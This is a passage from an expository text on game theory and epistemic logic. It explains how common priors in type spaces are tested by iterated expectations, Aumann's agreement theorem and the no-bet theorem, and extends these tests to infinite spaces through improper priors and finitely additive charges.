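Otherwise the consensus can depend on the network. If the limits of the iterated expectations depend only on whom we ask first, the consensus is a weighted average of the agents' own prior expectations. The weights are the agents' eigenvector centralities, which measure how much the others care about an agent, directly and through one another. The two sellers are equally central when each cares only about the other, which is why the consensus was halfway between 46/105 and 44/105. If Anna instead put half of her weight on other sellers like herself, her centrality would rise to 2/3 and the consensus to about 0.432.

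If the limits also depend on the rest of the order, centrality isn't enough to determine the consensus. Golub and Morris describe three agents in a circle, each of whom thinks that the neighbour on one side is too optimistic and the neighbour on the other side too pessimistic. The consensus is as high as these beliefs allow if everyone cares only about the neighbour who seems too optimistic, and as low as they allow if everyone cares only about the other neighbour, even though all three agents are equally central in both networks.

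Suppose each agent always expects the others to be a little more optimistic, on average, than she is, unless her own expectation is already close to the highest that anyone could hold. The consensus can then come close to that highest expectation, even if hardly any type holds it. This couldn't happen with a common prior, because the consensus would be the prior expectation, which is an average over all of an agent's types.

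## Testing by bets

If Anna and Ben expect different values for the same asset, they may be able to trade it at a price they both like. The bet test checks whether such a trade is possible whatever their costs turn out to be. It grew out of Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they give an event different probabilities.

### A direct proof of the agreement theorem

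The theorem followed from Samet's result on iterated expectations, but we can also prove it in a few lines from the invariance condition. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna gives an event E probability α and that Ben gives it β. Let C be the component that contains the true state. Then at every state in C, Anna gives E probability α and Ben gives it β.

Let p be a common prior with p(C) > 0, and apply Anna's invariance condition to the event E ∩ C. At states in C she is certain of C, so she gives E ∩ C probability α. At all other states she gives it probability zero. Therefore

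p(E ∩ C) = Σ p(ω) · t(ω)(E ∩ C) = α · p(C).

The same argument for Ben gives p(E ∩ C) = β · p(C), so α = β. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, even with a common prior. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states. The first person's information cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and the second's are {1,2,3} and {4}. Let E be {1,4}. The first person always gives E probability 1/2, while the second gives it 1/3 in {1,2,3} and 1 in {4}. In state 1, each knows the other's probability, but the probabilities differ. The second person can't rule out state 3, where the first wouldn't know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1, so the second person's probability is not common knowledge.

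People can make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them, but the announcements may also change the probabilities. Suppose two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and gives heads on the next toss probability 2/3, and the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising their probabilities until these are equal.

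Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions missing from Aumann's informal statement of the theorem. For example, it must be common knowledge among the agents which prior they share and that each of them updates by conditioning on it. These assumptions matter less for the test, because a type space already specifies what every agent believes at every state of the component, and the proof uses nothing else.

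### From events to quantities

The agreement theorem gives a necessary but far from sufficient condition for a common prior. Anna's low-cost type can assign an event only probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and her high-cost type only 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. Her probability for an event can be common knowledge only if both types assign the same number, which must then be 0 or 1. The event is then impossible or certain, and Ben agrees with her. The sellers therefore cannot agree to disagree about any event, so the inconsistent version passes Aumann's test.

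They can still agree to disagree about the value of an asset. Suppose an asset is worth 65 in state 1, 32 in state 2, nothing in state 3 and 72 in state 4. With low costs, Anna expects it to be worth 2/3 · 65 + 1/3 · 32 = 54. With high costs, she expects 3/4 · 72 = 54. In the inconsistent version, Ben expects 4/5 · 65 = 52 with low costs and 1/2 · 32 + 1/2 · 72 = 52 with high costs. It is therefore common knowledge that Anna expects 54 and Ben expects 52.

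A common prior rules this out, because the proof of the agreement theorem holds for expectations as well as probabilities. In the consistent version, Ben's high-cost type expects 56 instead of 52. His expectation then depends on his costs, so it isn't common knowledge, and under the common prior it averages 54, the same as Anna's.

Bonanno and Nehring make the same point with an example by the economist Faruk Gul. It has the same pattern of cells as the sellers' example, and no common prior. Aumann's condition on events holds trivially there too, but there is a quantity that one agent always expects to be 0.11 and the other 0.12.

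Even without a common prior, common knowledge limits how far two agents can disagree. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) starts from the two invariant distributions that determine the limits of iterated expectations, which we called r and q for the sellers. If both agents' expectations of f are common knowledge, they differ by exactly |(r − q)f|. For the sellers, r − q is (2, −2, −2, 2)/105, which gives the difference of 2 for the asset. For a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 4/105, or about 0.04.

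### The no-bet theorem

A bet assigns each agent a payoff at every state, and the payoffs of all the agents add up to zero at every state. It is agreeable if every agent has a strictly positive expected gain at every state. All the agents would then accept it whatever they had learned, and this would be common knowledge. (The test assumes that they care only about expected money, so that risk doesn't put them off.)

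The no-bet theorem states that a finite type space has a common prior exactly when it has no agreeable bet.

In the inconsistent version, Anna could buy the asset from Ben for 53, and each of them would always expect to gain 1. In another agreeable bet, with smaller stakes, Ben pays Anna 5 in state 1 and 8 in state 4, and she pays him 9 in state 2 and 21 in state 3. Anna's payoffs are then (5, −9, −21, 8).

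| Type | Payoffs to this seller | Expected gain, inconsistent version | Expected gain, consistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, low costs | 5 in state 1, −9 in state 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Anna, high costs | −21 in state 3, 8 in state 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Ben, low costs | −5 in state 1, 21 in state 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Ben, high costs | 9 in state 2, −8 in state 4 | 1/2 | −6/5 |

No payoffs would work in the consistent version. To see why, suppose that p is a common prior, and let f_A and f_B be the two sellers' payoffs in an agreeable bet. By the invariance condition, each seller's expected payoff under p equals the average of that seller's later expectations:

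p f_A = p(E_A f_A) and p f_B = p(E_B f_B).

Both right-hand sides are positive because they are averages of positive numbers. But f_A + f_B is zero at every state, so the left-hand sides must add up to zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any number of agents. In the consistent version, Anna's expected gains from the bet in the table average 0.6 · 1/3 + 0.4 · 3/4 = 0.5 under the common prior, and Ben's average 0.5 · 1/5 − 0.5 · 6/5 = −0.5.

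Ben might still want this bet in the consistent version if his costs were low, but *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) explains why the sellers would not go through with it. Being willing to bet reveals information, and if two people share a prior, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

Suppose Ben says he would accept. Anna can infer that his costs are low, since otherwise he would expect to lose 6/5. If her own costs are high, she now knows that the state is 3, where she would lose 21, so she refuses. If she accepts, Ben can infer that her costs are low too. He then knows that the state is 1, where he would lose 5, and he withdraws. In the inconsistent version, both sellers accept whatever their costs are, so neither learns anything from the other's acceptance.

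### Building a bet from a cycle

The other half of the theorem is harder, because we have to show that a bet exists whenever a common prior doesn't. In *Countable spaces and common priors*, Hellman constructs the bet from a cycle whose probability ratios don't multiply to one. If the product is above one, we first reverse the cycle. For the sellers, the reversed cycle is 1–3–4–2–1, and its product is 2/3.

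1. Ben offers to pay 5 in state 1. His low-cost type considers state 1 four times as likely as state 3, so he must receive more than 20 in state 3. Let him receive 21.
2. Anna pays these 21. Her high-cost type considers state 3 a third as likely as state 4, so she must receive more than 7 in state 4. Let her receive 8.
3. Ben pays these 8. His high-cost type considers states 4 and 2 equally likely, so he must receive more than 8 in state 2. Let him receive 9.
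4. Anna pays these 9. Her low-cost type considers state 2 half as likely as state 1, so she must receive more than 4.50 in state 1. The 5 that Ben offered at the start is enough.

If we hadn't rounded up at each step, Anna would have needed 5 · 4 · 1/3 · 1 · 1/2 ≈ 3.33 at the end. The difference between this and 5 leaves room for everyone to gain. In the consistent version, Ben's high-cost type considers state 4 one and a half times as likely as state 2, so the factors multiplying 5 have a product of one. Anna would then need more than Ben offers in state 1 when we return to that state, whatever his offer is.

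A larger space may have states outside the cycle and agents who don't take part in it. Hellman gives each of these agents a small share of the payments at the cycle's states. He then adds the remaining states one at a time. Each time, some agent can't tell the new state from one that the bet already covers. She has expected gain to spare in that cell, so she can pay the others a little in the new state. The construction is even easier at a state to which an agent assigns probability zero when it occurs, because promising money there doesn't lower his expected gain.

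Together with the method for building a prior from the ratios, this gives an algorithm that always ends with either a common prior or an agreeable bet. Earlier proofs of the theorem all relied on some version of a result about separating convex sets.

### Separating the agents' priors

Samet gives the shortest of these proofs. An agent's priors form the convex hull of her types, so if two agents have no common prior, their sets of priors are two convex sets that don't meet. Both sets are also closed and bounded. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is then a list of coefficients g, one for each state, and a number c such that

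xg > c > yg, for every prior x of the first agent and every prior y of the second.

Subtracting c from every coefficient of g gives f. The entries of x add up to one, so xf = xg − c, and likewise yf = yg − c. Therefore xf > 0 > yf. Since each type is itself a prior, the first agent's expectation of f is positive at every type, and the second agent's is negative at every type. If the second agent pays f to the first, both expect to gain.

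In the tetrahedron of distributions over the four states, the line segments that represent the sellers' priors miss each other in the inconsistent version, so a plane fits between them. The bet (5, −9, −21, 8) corresponds to the plane

5x₁ − 9x₂ − 21x₃ + 8x₄ = 0.

We can also find a plane by drawing a line between the closest points of the two segments and placing the plane halfway along this line, at right angles to it. Up to scale, this gives the payoffs (12, −21, −53, 19), which are what Anna gets if she buys the asset for 53. Both segments are parallel to this plane, so neither seller's expected gain depends on costs. In the consistent version, the segments cross at (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3), so no plane can have them strictly on opposite sides.

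With three agents, any two sets of priors may meet even though no point belongs to all three, so separating the sets in pairs isn't enough. Samet's solution is to combine the agents' priors into one long list (x₁, …, xₙ), with a prior for each agent. If there is no common prior, none of these lists has the form (p, …, p), with the same distribution in every place. A hyperplane then separates the set of lists of priors from the set of lists (p, …, p). After a shift like the one above, its coefficients give each agent i payoffs g_i such that

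Σ x_i g_i > 0 for all priors x_i of the agents, and Σ p g_i < 0 for every distribution p.

We still have to turn these payoffs into an agreeable bet:

- The second inequality also holds if p is concentrated on a single state, so the payoffs add up to less than zero at every state. We raise some of them until they add up to exactly zero, which can only increase the agents' expected gains.
- By the first inequality, the sum of the agents' lowest expected gains is positive, although some agents may still expect a loss. Fixed side payments between the agents can share out this total so that everyone always expects to gain.

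A bet between two agents is a disagreement about a single quantity, since one agent receives what the other pays. When three or more agents bet, each may be evaluating a different quantity, and there may be no single quantity about which it is common knowledge that any two of them disagree.

### Profits for an outsider

An outsider who notices that Anna and Ben's beliefs are inconsistent can profit without risk. She buys the asset from Ben for 52.50 and sells it to Anna for 53.50. Anna and Ben each expect to gain 0.50 whatever their costs are, and the outsider makes a profit of 1 in every state. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that people are willing to accept even though, as a group, they are certain to lose. Lehrer and Samet prove that an agreeable bet exists exactly when such a Dutch book does. The outsider turns the bet into a Dutch book by charging each agent half of his or her expected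 gain.

A related test needs much less information than a type space contains. It uses only the joint distribution of the probabilities that several people come to assign to a single event. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) give a no-trade condition that determines which of these distributions could come from a common prior.

The form of the condition in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) can be pictured as an outsider trading tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. She buys from or sells to each person at a price equal to that person's probability for the event, and the number of tickets may depend on this probability. A common prior is possible exactly when no trading plan would give her a positive average profit if the event always turned out in whichever way was worse for her.

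For example, suppose that half of the time Anna gives an event probability 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2, and the other half of the time these are reversed. Each gives it 0.5 on average, so neither looks wrong alone. But the outsider can always sell a ticket to one of them for 0.80 and buy one from the other for 0.20. The payouts on the two tickets cancel out, and she keeps 0.60 whether or not the event happens, so no common prior could produce this pattern.

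### Who proved the theorem

The half of the theorem that rules out bets under a common prior is older than the converse. Morris's 2020 paper describes how several people arrived at the converse. He proved it in his 1991 doctoral thesis, then included it in the appendix of *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994), whose main text deals mostly with risk-averse traders. He later found that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly shown much the same thing in a 1990 paper about games whose players leave an outsider no opportunity for a riskless profit.

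Morris writes that he didn't consider the result very important at the time. To him it showed that people with different priors don't always have a reason to trade. In the consistent version, suppose Anna thinks her costs are equally likely to be low or high before she learns them, while Ben thinks they are low with probability 0.6. They could bet on her costs at that point. But if their later beliefs are those in the table of types, no agreeable bet remains once each seller knows his or her own costs.

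Yossi Feinberg looked for a way to express the existence of a common prior purely in terms of present beliefs. Feinberg (1995), in *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem*, showed that in a variety of cases agents without a common prior have common knowledge of a disagreement. For finite spaces, he derived the theorem from the minmax theorem for zero-sum games, without knowing of Morris's proof. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, extended the theorem to infinite spaces that meet a compactness condition. He also restated the existence of a common prior using only what the agents now know and believe, without mentioning states.

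Bonanno and Nehring proved a version for two agents in a finite space. It applies at a particular state and allows the agents to be certain of things that are false. Samet wrote his paper in response to this work, and he credits all of these authors with the result. He calls his own geometric approach "rather crude" because it doesn't establish, for instance, when a common prior is unique.

### Agreeable and acceptable bets

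The four-state example we have tested so far has a single component. If we add state 5, in which the market has closed, the inconsistent version no longer has an agreeable bet. Both sellers know the state when it is 5, so one can expect to gain there only if the other expects to lose. This fits the theorem, because (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) is a common prior for the whole space.

The sellers can still make the old bet and call it off if the market has closed. Anna's payoffs are then (5, −9, −21, 8, 0). Both sellers expect to gain in states 1 to 4, and neither expects to lose in state 5. Such a bet is acceptable, meaning that no agent expects a loss at any state and at least one expects a strict gain at some state.

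Morris's theorem states that a finite type space has no acceptable bet exactly when it has a common prior with full support, meaning one that gives every type positive probability. The inconsistent version with state 5 has no such prior, so it has an acceptable bet. In the consistent version, (0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.15, 0.5) is a common prior with full support, so there is no acceptable bet.

Full support matters when we average the expected gains. Without it, the only type with a strict gain from an acceptable bet might have prior probability zero. The average would then be zero, which is no contradiction. With full support, any strict gain makes the average positive.

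For the converse, Morris uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. By this lemma, if there is no acceptable bet, we can find a weight for every state and a strictly positive weight for every type such that

(weight of the type) × (probability the type gives the state) = weight of the state, for every state in the type's cell.

The weights of the states, scaled to add up to one, form a common prior. The weight of a type is then its prior probability, and since every type has a positive weight, the prior has full support.

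If every agent always gives the actual state positive probability, the two kinds of bet differ only in spaces with several components. Suppose only one type expects a gain from an acceptable bet. She can pay the other agents a small amount in each state of her cell and still expect to gain. They then expect to gain in their cells that overlap hers, and can pass on part of that gain in the same way. Repeating this gives every type in the component an expected gain, which makes the bet agreeable there, but the gains can't pass to another component. An agreeable bet for the whole space therefore exists only if no component has a common prior, whereas an acceptable bet exists if at least one component lacks a common prior.

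If agents can rule out the actual state, even a single-component space can have an acceptable bet but no agreeable bet. This happens in the single-component space with the regulator, who is certain of state 5 in both state 1 and state 5. The sellers' bet is still acceptable if his payoff is zero, but there is still no agreeable bet because all three agents are certain of state 5 when it occurs.

Hellman and Pintér describe the two kinds of bet geometrically. For two agents, an agreeable bet corresponds to a hyperplane between the agents' sets of priors, with a gap on either side. For an acceptable bet, the hyperplane may touch both sets but can't contain both entirely. In the inconsistent five-state example, any hyperplane between the sellers' two triangles of priors must pass through the corner they share, as the one for the bet (5, −9, −21, 8, 0) does.

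## Testing in infinite type spaces

Solving for a prior, multiplying ratios, iterating expectations and looking for bets all give the same answer in a finite space, but they can disagree in an infinite one. In some infinite spaces, single cells have probability zero, so we can't condition on them. In others, the agents' beliefs never conflict, but any weights with the right ratios add up to infinity, so they can't be normalized into a prior.

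### Cells of probability zero

When a prior gives a cell probability zero, choosing whatever belief looks natural there can lead to error. Hellman and Pintér give an example in *Charges and Bets*. A lottery draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Ben learns nothing about it. Anna learns that it is one of two numbers, y or 0.9 + y/9, where y is below 0.9. Each has prior probability zero. Since the prior is uniform, Anna gives them 1/2 each.

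Now let Anna pay Ben 1 if the number is below 0.9, and Ben pay her 2 otherwise. Anna always expects to gain 1/2. Ben expects to gain 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.7. They seem to have started from the same prior, yet they have an agreeable bet.

The problem is that the uniform distribution isn't a prior for Anna, because it fails the integral form of the invariance condition. It gives the numbers below 0.9 a probability of 0.9, but her average posterior for them is 1/2. It would be a prior for her if she gave 0.9 to the lower number of each pair and 0.1 to the higher, because the pairing squeezes an interval of length 0.9 into one of length 0.1. She would then expect to lose 0.7 and would refuse the bet.

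Hellman and Pintér define priors by the integral equation rather than by conditioning on each cell. If we change Anna's beliefs in a set of cells with total probability zero, all the integrals stay the same, so the test can't detect a conflict that occurs only in those cells.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, use the integral equation to define consistency for a single state. In effect, a state is consistent if it lies in the support of some distribution that is invariant for every player. They claim that each player can test this and compute the common distribution from her own information, and that she assigns probability zero to making an error. Roughly, she starts with the states she considers possible, adds the states that the other players would consider possible there, and repeats this until there are no new states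 to add. She then looks for a common prior on the resulting set.

The word "subjective" matters because, at state 2 of Di Tillio's three-state example, one agent would find the common prior (1, 0, 0) and the other would find (0, 0, 1). Both priors give the actual state probability zero, but both agents are certain that they have made no mistake.

A similar question arises with infinitely many agents. Suppose a market has a very large number of sellers, and everyone knows that the share with low costs is either 3/4 or 1/4. Under a common prior that treats the sellers alike, a seller's own costs are evidence about this share. Low costs multiply the prior odds of the higher share by 3, and high costs divide them by 3, so the low-cost sellers' odds must be nine times the high-cost sellers' odds. If the low-cost sellers' odds are 3 to 1 and the high-cost sellers' odds are 1 to 3, their beliefs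 fit a common prior that gives the two shares equal probability. No such prior exists if the high-cost sellers' odds are 1 to 1 instead. *Incomplete-Information Games in Large Populations with Anonymity* (Hellwig, 2022) studies when beliefs about the distribution of types in a large population are compatible with a common prior.

### A countable space without a common prior

With countably many states we can give every cell positive weight, but a different problem appears. Suppose Anna's computer may send Ben's a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, and any message can get lost. The state is the total number of messages sent. Each person knows only how many their own computer has sent, so Anna's cells are {0}, {1,2}, {3,4} and so on, and Ben's are {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on. Lehrer and Samet call this the simplest infinite case of interest. It has the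 same information structure as Ariel Rubinstein's email game of 1989, a standard example in the study of common knowledge.

Let Anna and Ben split their probability evenly in every cell with two states. Hellman uses these beliefs in *Countable spaces and common priors*. Invariance for Ben requires p(0) = p(1), invariance for Anna requires p(1) = p(2), and so on without end, so all states must have the same probability. The probabilities then sum to zero or infinity rather than 1, so no common prior exists.

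The type space passes the cycle test. Its states form a line, so every cycle returns along the same steps and has ratio one. If we cut the line off after some state, the uniform distribution is a common prior for the remaining states. Building a prior from ratios also works on the whole line until the last step, where we have to divide each state's weight by the total. Every state has weight 1, so the total is infinite and we can't divide by it.

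Such weights are called an improper prior. Within each cell, they have a finite total and are proportional to the probabilities in the agent's type, so dividing them by that total gives the right posterior. The weights also determine how likely one finite set of states is relative to another, but they don't give a probability for any of these sets.

Anna and Ben also have an agreeable bet. Let Anna's payoff in state n be

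(−1)ⁿ(1 − 2^−(n+1)),

and let Ben's be the opposite.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to Anna | 1/2 | −3/4 | 7/8 | −15/16 | 31/32 |
| Anna's expected gain | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Ben's expected gain | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/128 |

The bet is bounded because nobody pays more than 1. Both always expect to gain, but their expected gains shrink to zero as the number of messages grows.

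A bounded bet can't avoid this. Suppose each of them always expects to gain at least δ. Ben must then pay Anna at least δ in state 0. To make up for this, she must pay him at least 3δ in state 1, he must pay her at least 5δ in state 2, and so on. However small δ is, the payments eventually exceed any bound.

### How the weights determine the bets

Anna and Ben could hold other beliefs in the same cells. If these beliefs are all positive, they determine an improper prior up to scale. Let w(n) be the prior's weight on state n.

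In any agreeable bet, Ben must pay in state 0, because Anna knows when she is there. Anna must then pay in state 1, Ben in state 2, and so on in turn. Each of them pays in the earlier state of a cell and receives money in the later one. For this to be worth while, the payment times the weight must be larger in the later state:

w(n+1) · payment(n+1) > w(n) · payment(n).

Bounded payments can satisfy this if the weights stay above some positive number. If the weights come arbitrarily close to zero, the payments must grow without limit, so no bounded agreeable bet exists.

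Feinberg's example of a failure of the no-bet theorem uses the fact that weights can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. Ben splits his probability evenly within each of his cells, and Anna does the same in most of hers. But in {1,2}, {5,6}, {13,14} and so on, at intervals that keep doubling, Anna considers the earlier state twice as likely as the later one. The weights are therefore 1 for states 0 and 1, 1/2 for states 2 to 5, 1/4 for states 6 to 13, and so on. Each block has twice as many states as the one before and half the weight per state, so every block has a total weight of 2. The sum over all blocks is infinite, so there is no common prior. There is also no bounded agreeable bet, because the payments would have to double from block to block.

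Lehrer and Samet distinguish three levels of consistency in countable spaces. For spaces with Anna and Ben's cells and positive types, they describe each level by its weights:

| Level | Weights | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consistency | They have a finite total, so a common prior exists | See below |
| Consistency | They come arbitrarily close to zero | No bounded agreeable bet |
| Weak consistency | w(n), divided by the total weight up to n, comes arbitrarily close to zero | No bounded bet whose expected gains all exceed a fixed positive amount |

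Their definition of "consistent" therefore requires less than Harsanyi's. Feinberg's example and the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are both consistent in their sense but not strongly consistent. The even split is only weakly consistent.

Some beliefs fail even the weakest requirement. Suppose that Anna and Ben each consider the later state of every two-state cell twice as likely as the earlier one. If Ben pays Anna 1 in even states and Anna pays Ben 1 in odd states, each has an expected gain of at least 1/3 in every state. These beliefs also have an improper prior, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so we can infer little from the existence of an improper prior alone about whether the agents can bet.

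Lehrer and Samet also characterise the levels by beliefs, for all countable spaces with finitely many agents. They measure how far a distribution is from each agent's set of priors by summing the differences over all states. A space is weakly consistent if, for every ε > 0, some distribution is within ε of every agent's set of priors.

The even split meets this condition. The uniform distribution on the first N states, where N is even, is a prior for Ben. It is not a prior for Anna, because her last cell, {N − 1, N}, contains only one state with positive probability. Moving half of that state's probability to state N gives one of her priors, so the distance from her priors is at most 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

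For the middle level, the distance ε must become negligible relative to some cell's probability under these near-priors. The uniform distributions on the first N states don't meet this requirement, because they give Anna's cell {1,2} probability 2/N, which shrinks at the same rate as ε. In Feinberg's example, we can cut off the improper prior at a late state and rescale it. The states at the cut then have much less weight than those at the start, so ε shrinks faster than the probability of {1,2} as the cut moves later.

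A common prior, the top level, also has an equivalent in terms of bets in which every agent's expected loss stays below ε. A common prior exists exactly when, for some agent at some state, the largest expected gain from such bets shrinks to zero as ε does.

### Improper priors in other countable spaces

Aviad Heifetz had conjectured in 2006 that agents have no agreeable bet exactly when they have a common improper prior. Hellman proved half of this. In a countable space with finitely many agents:

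- If a common prior exists, there is no bounded agreeable bet.
- If not even a common improper prior exists, there is a bounded agreeable bet.

The even split refutes the other half of the conjecture, because it has an improper prior and a bounded agreeable bet. The bet test is inconclusive for type spaces that fall between the two cases in Hellman's theorem. Feinberg's example and the even split both have an improper prior and no common prior, but only the even split has a bounded agreeable bet.

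The proof of the second statement is easiest to follow when all types are positive. If there is no improper prior, the ratios around some cycle don't multiply to one. A cycle has finitely many states, so the construction for finite spaces gives a bet on it. Hellman extends this bet to larger and larger finite sets of states, and scales each version so that no payoff exceeds 1. He then adds the versions with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The sum is a bounded bet from which every agent expects to gain at every state.

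The finite theorem still holds in full if at least one agent has only finitely many cells, so a common prior exists exactly when there is no bounded agreeable bet. For example, Ben could have infinitely many possible cost levels as long as Anna had only ten.

Lehrer and Samet also show that a bounded agreeable bet exists if an infinite space has a single component and positive types, and the weights in its improper prior all exceed some positive number. Their proof doesn't describe the bet, and they leave open how to construct one from the improper prior.

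### Why the bets must be bounded

Both agents can expect to gain from an unbounded bet even when they have a common prior. Suppose that Anna and Ben consider the earlier state of each two-state cell twice as likely as the later one. Their common prior gives states 0, 1, 2 and so on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose also that Ben pays Anna 1 in state 0, Anna pays Ben 3 in state 1, Ben pays Anna 7 in state 2, Anna pays Ben 15 in state 3, and so on. In every two-state cell, the agent whose cell it is expects to gain 1/3, and in state 0 Anna gains 1.

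The usual proof against such bets does not apply here because Anna's expected payoff under the prior is undefined. Its terms are 1/2, −3/4, 7/8, −15/16 and so on, and their sum does not converge.

Lehrer and Samet show that if an infinite component has only finite cells and all types are positive, an unbounded agreeable bet exists whether or not there is a common prior. A test that allowed unbounded bets would therefore reject all these spaces.

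Infinite cells can prevent even unbounded bets. In an example of Hellman's, the states are all the integers. Anna recognises every negative number but can't distinguish between 0, 1, 2 and so on, while Ben recognises every positive number but can't distinguish between 0, −1, −2 and so on. Their beliefs come from a common prior. In an agreeable bet, Ben would have to pay Anna at every negative number, and she would have to pay him at every positive one. Whoever paid at 0 would therefore pay everywhere in their infinite cell, and if nobody paid at 0, neither could expect to gain in theirs.

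### Iterated expectations that tend to zero

In countable spaces, iterated expectations work better than bets as a test for a common prior, but the test needs one correction. In the even-split example, let f be 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. If Anna answers first and the true state is 0, she expects f to be 1. Ben's answers are then 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, 35/128 and so on. His hundredth answer is still about 0.056, but the sequence tends to zero. It also tends to zero if Ben answers first, or if f singles out any other state.

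The two orders give the same limit for every single state, although there is no common prior. In a finite space this would prove consistency. Hellman's theorem for countable spaces therefore also requires the limits to be non-zero. Suppose that all types are positive and there is a single component. Then a common prior exists exactly when, for every bounded non-negative f that is not zero everywhere, all orders that keep repeating one round of the agents lead to the same non-zero limit. This limit is again the expectation of f under the common prior.

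The zeros arise because a Markov chain that moves by Ben's matrix and then Anna's spreads out along an infinite line, so the probability of finding it at any particular state tends to zero. In a finite space, the probabilities can't all tend to zero because they sum to one. On the infinite line, the product matrix may not even have an invariant distribution to test as a candidate.

For the same reason, the limits can't identify an improper prior. In spaces with Anna and Ben's cells and positive types, the limit for every single state is zero whenever there is no common prior, whether the weights are all equal, shrink slowly or double at every step.

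### What compactness restores

A metric space is compact if every infinite sequence of its states has a subsequence that approaches some state in the space. The line of messages isn't compact, because no subsequence of the states 0, 1, 2 and so on approaches a state in the line.

Feinberg showed that the no-bet theorem holds in compact spaces if types and bets vary continuously with the state. Heifetz later gave a short proof similar to Samet's. Under these conditions, the agents' sets of priors are also compact, so if they have no point in common, a hyperplane strictly separates them. In the even split, the sets of priors come arbitrarily close to each other without meeting, as the uniform distributions on the first N states show.

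We can make the line of messages compact by adding a state ∞ that the other states approach, and assuming that both agents are certain of ∞ when it occurs. Their types then vary continuously, because a belief split evenly between two very late states is close to certainty of ∞. The theorem now holds, but only because the new state allows a common prior that assigns probability one to ∞ and zero to every finite number of messages. Adding ∞ is the infinite version of adding a state in which everyone knows that the market has closed.

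The old bet doesn't extend to the new space. It would no longer be agreeable, because at ∞ one person can gain only if the other loses. It wouldn't be continuous either, because Anna's payoffs keep jumping between values near 1 and values near −1 as the state approaches ∞.

For iterated expectations, Hellman proves a compact version of Samet's theorem in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*. Besides compactness and continuity, he needs a reference measure under which:

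- every state lies in an event of positive measure that no agent can distinguish from it;
- every agent gives positive probability to any event of positive measure that contains the actual state.

These conditions prevent the Markov chain from getting stuck. They also exclude a seller whose costs can take any value between 0 and 1, because they require every cell to have positive measure, and at most countably many cells can.

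Hellman's test uses running averages of the answers instead of the answers themselves. If the answers alternated between 0 and 1 forever, their running averages would still converge to 1/2. With a single component, a common prior exists exactly when, for each f, these averages converge to the same value under every order that repeats one round of the agents, apart from exceptions of probability zero. So we can't reject a common prior just because the answers keep oscillating. Hellman leaves open whether the result extends to orders that never settle into a repeating pattern, which Samet's theorem for finite type spaces covers.

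### Admitting charges as priors

Another way to restore the no-bet theorem is to allow priors that are charges, meaning probabilities that are finitely additive but need not be countably additive. A charge can give each state in a countable space probability zero and the whole space probability one.

In the even split, we can obtain a charge from the uniform distributions on the first N states. As N grows, these have no limit among ordinary probability distributions, but the set of charges is compact in a suitable topology, so some charge is a limit point. This charge gives every finite set of states probability zero and the even-numbered states probability 1/2. It also satisfies the invariance condition for both agents, so it is a common prior in the wider sense.

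Yet we have already found an agreeable bet in this space. Hellman and Pintér therefore require every agent's expected gain to exceed some fixed positive amount at every state. The expected gains in our bet shrink to zero, so their average is zero under a charge that assigns zero to every finite set, which is consistent with the payoffs summing to zero.

With this definition of an agreeable bet, the theorem holds for every type space. A common prior, which may be a charge, exists exactly when there is no agreeable bet. The space doesn't have to be countable or compact, and there can be infinitely many agents as long as each bet involves only finitely many of them.

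The result agrees with Lehrer and Samet's lowest level. Hellman and Pintér show that if the types are ordinary probability distributions, a charge can serve as a common prior exactly when, for every ε > 0, some ordinary distribution is within ε of all the agents' priors. Feinberg's example and the even split pass this test, but the space with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails it.

They also prove a graded version in which each agent demands an expected gain of more than a fraction ε of the largest amount she could win or lose. Such a bet exists exactly when the agents' sets of priors still have no charge in common after we enlarge each set by ε.

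Some familiar properties of priors fail at this level of generality. Even a single component may have more than one common prior. In the even split, let A be the set of states whose number has an even number of digits: 10 to 99, 1,000 to 9,999, and so on. The uniform distribution on the first 100 states gives A probability 0.9, on the first 1,000 states 0.09, on the first 10,000 states 0.909, and so on. By choosing which of these distributions to follow, we can find one common prior that gives A probability 10/11 and another that gives it 1/11.

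Conditioning on every cell also no longer guarantees invariance. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and then a positive whole number is chosen. After heads, the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... After tails, the number is chosen according to a charge that gives each number probability zero but the set of all numbers probability one. Anna sees the number but not the coin. Each number has positive probability together with heads and zero probability together with tails, so conditioning on the number makes her certain of heads. Her average posterior for heads is therefore 1, although the prior probability is 1/2. The law of total probability fails here because it would require summing over infinitely many cells.

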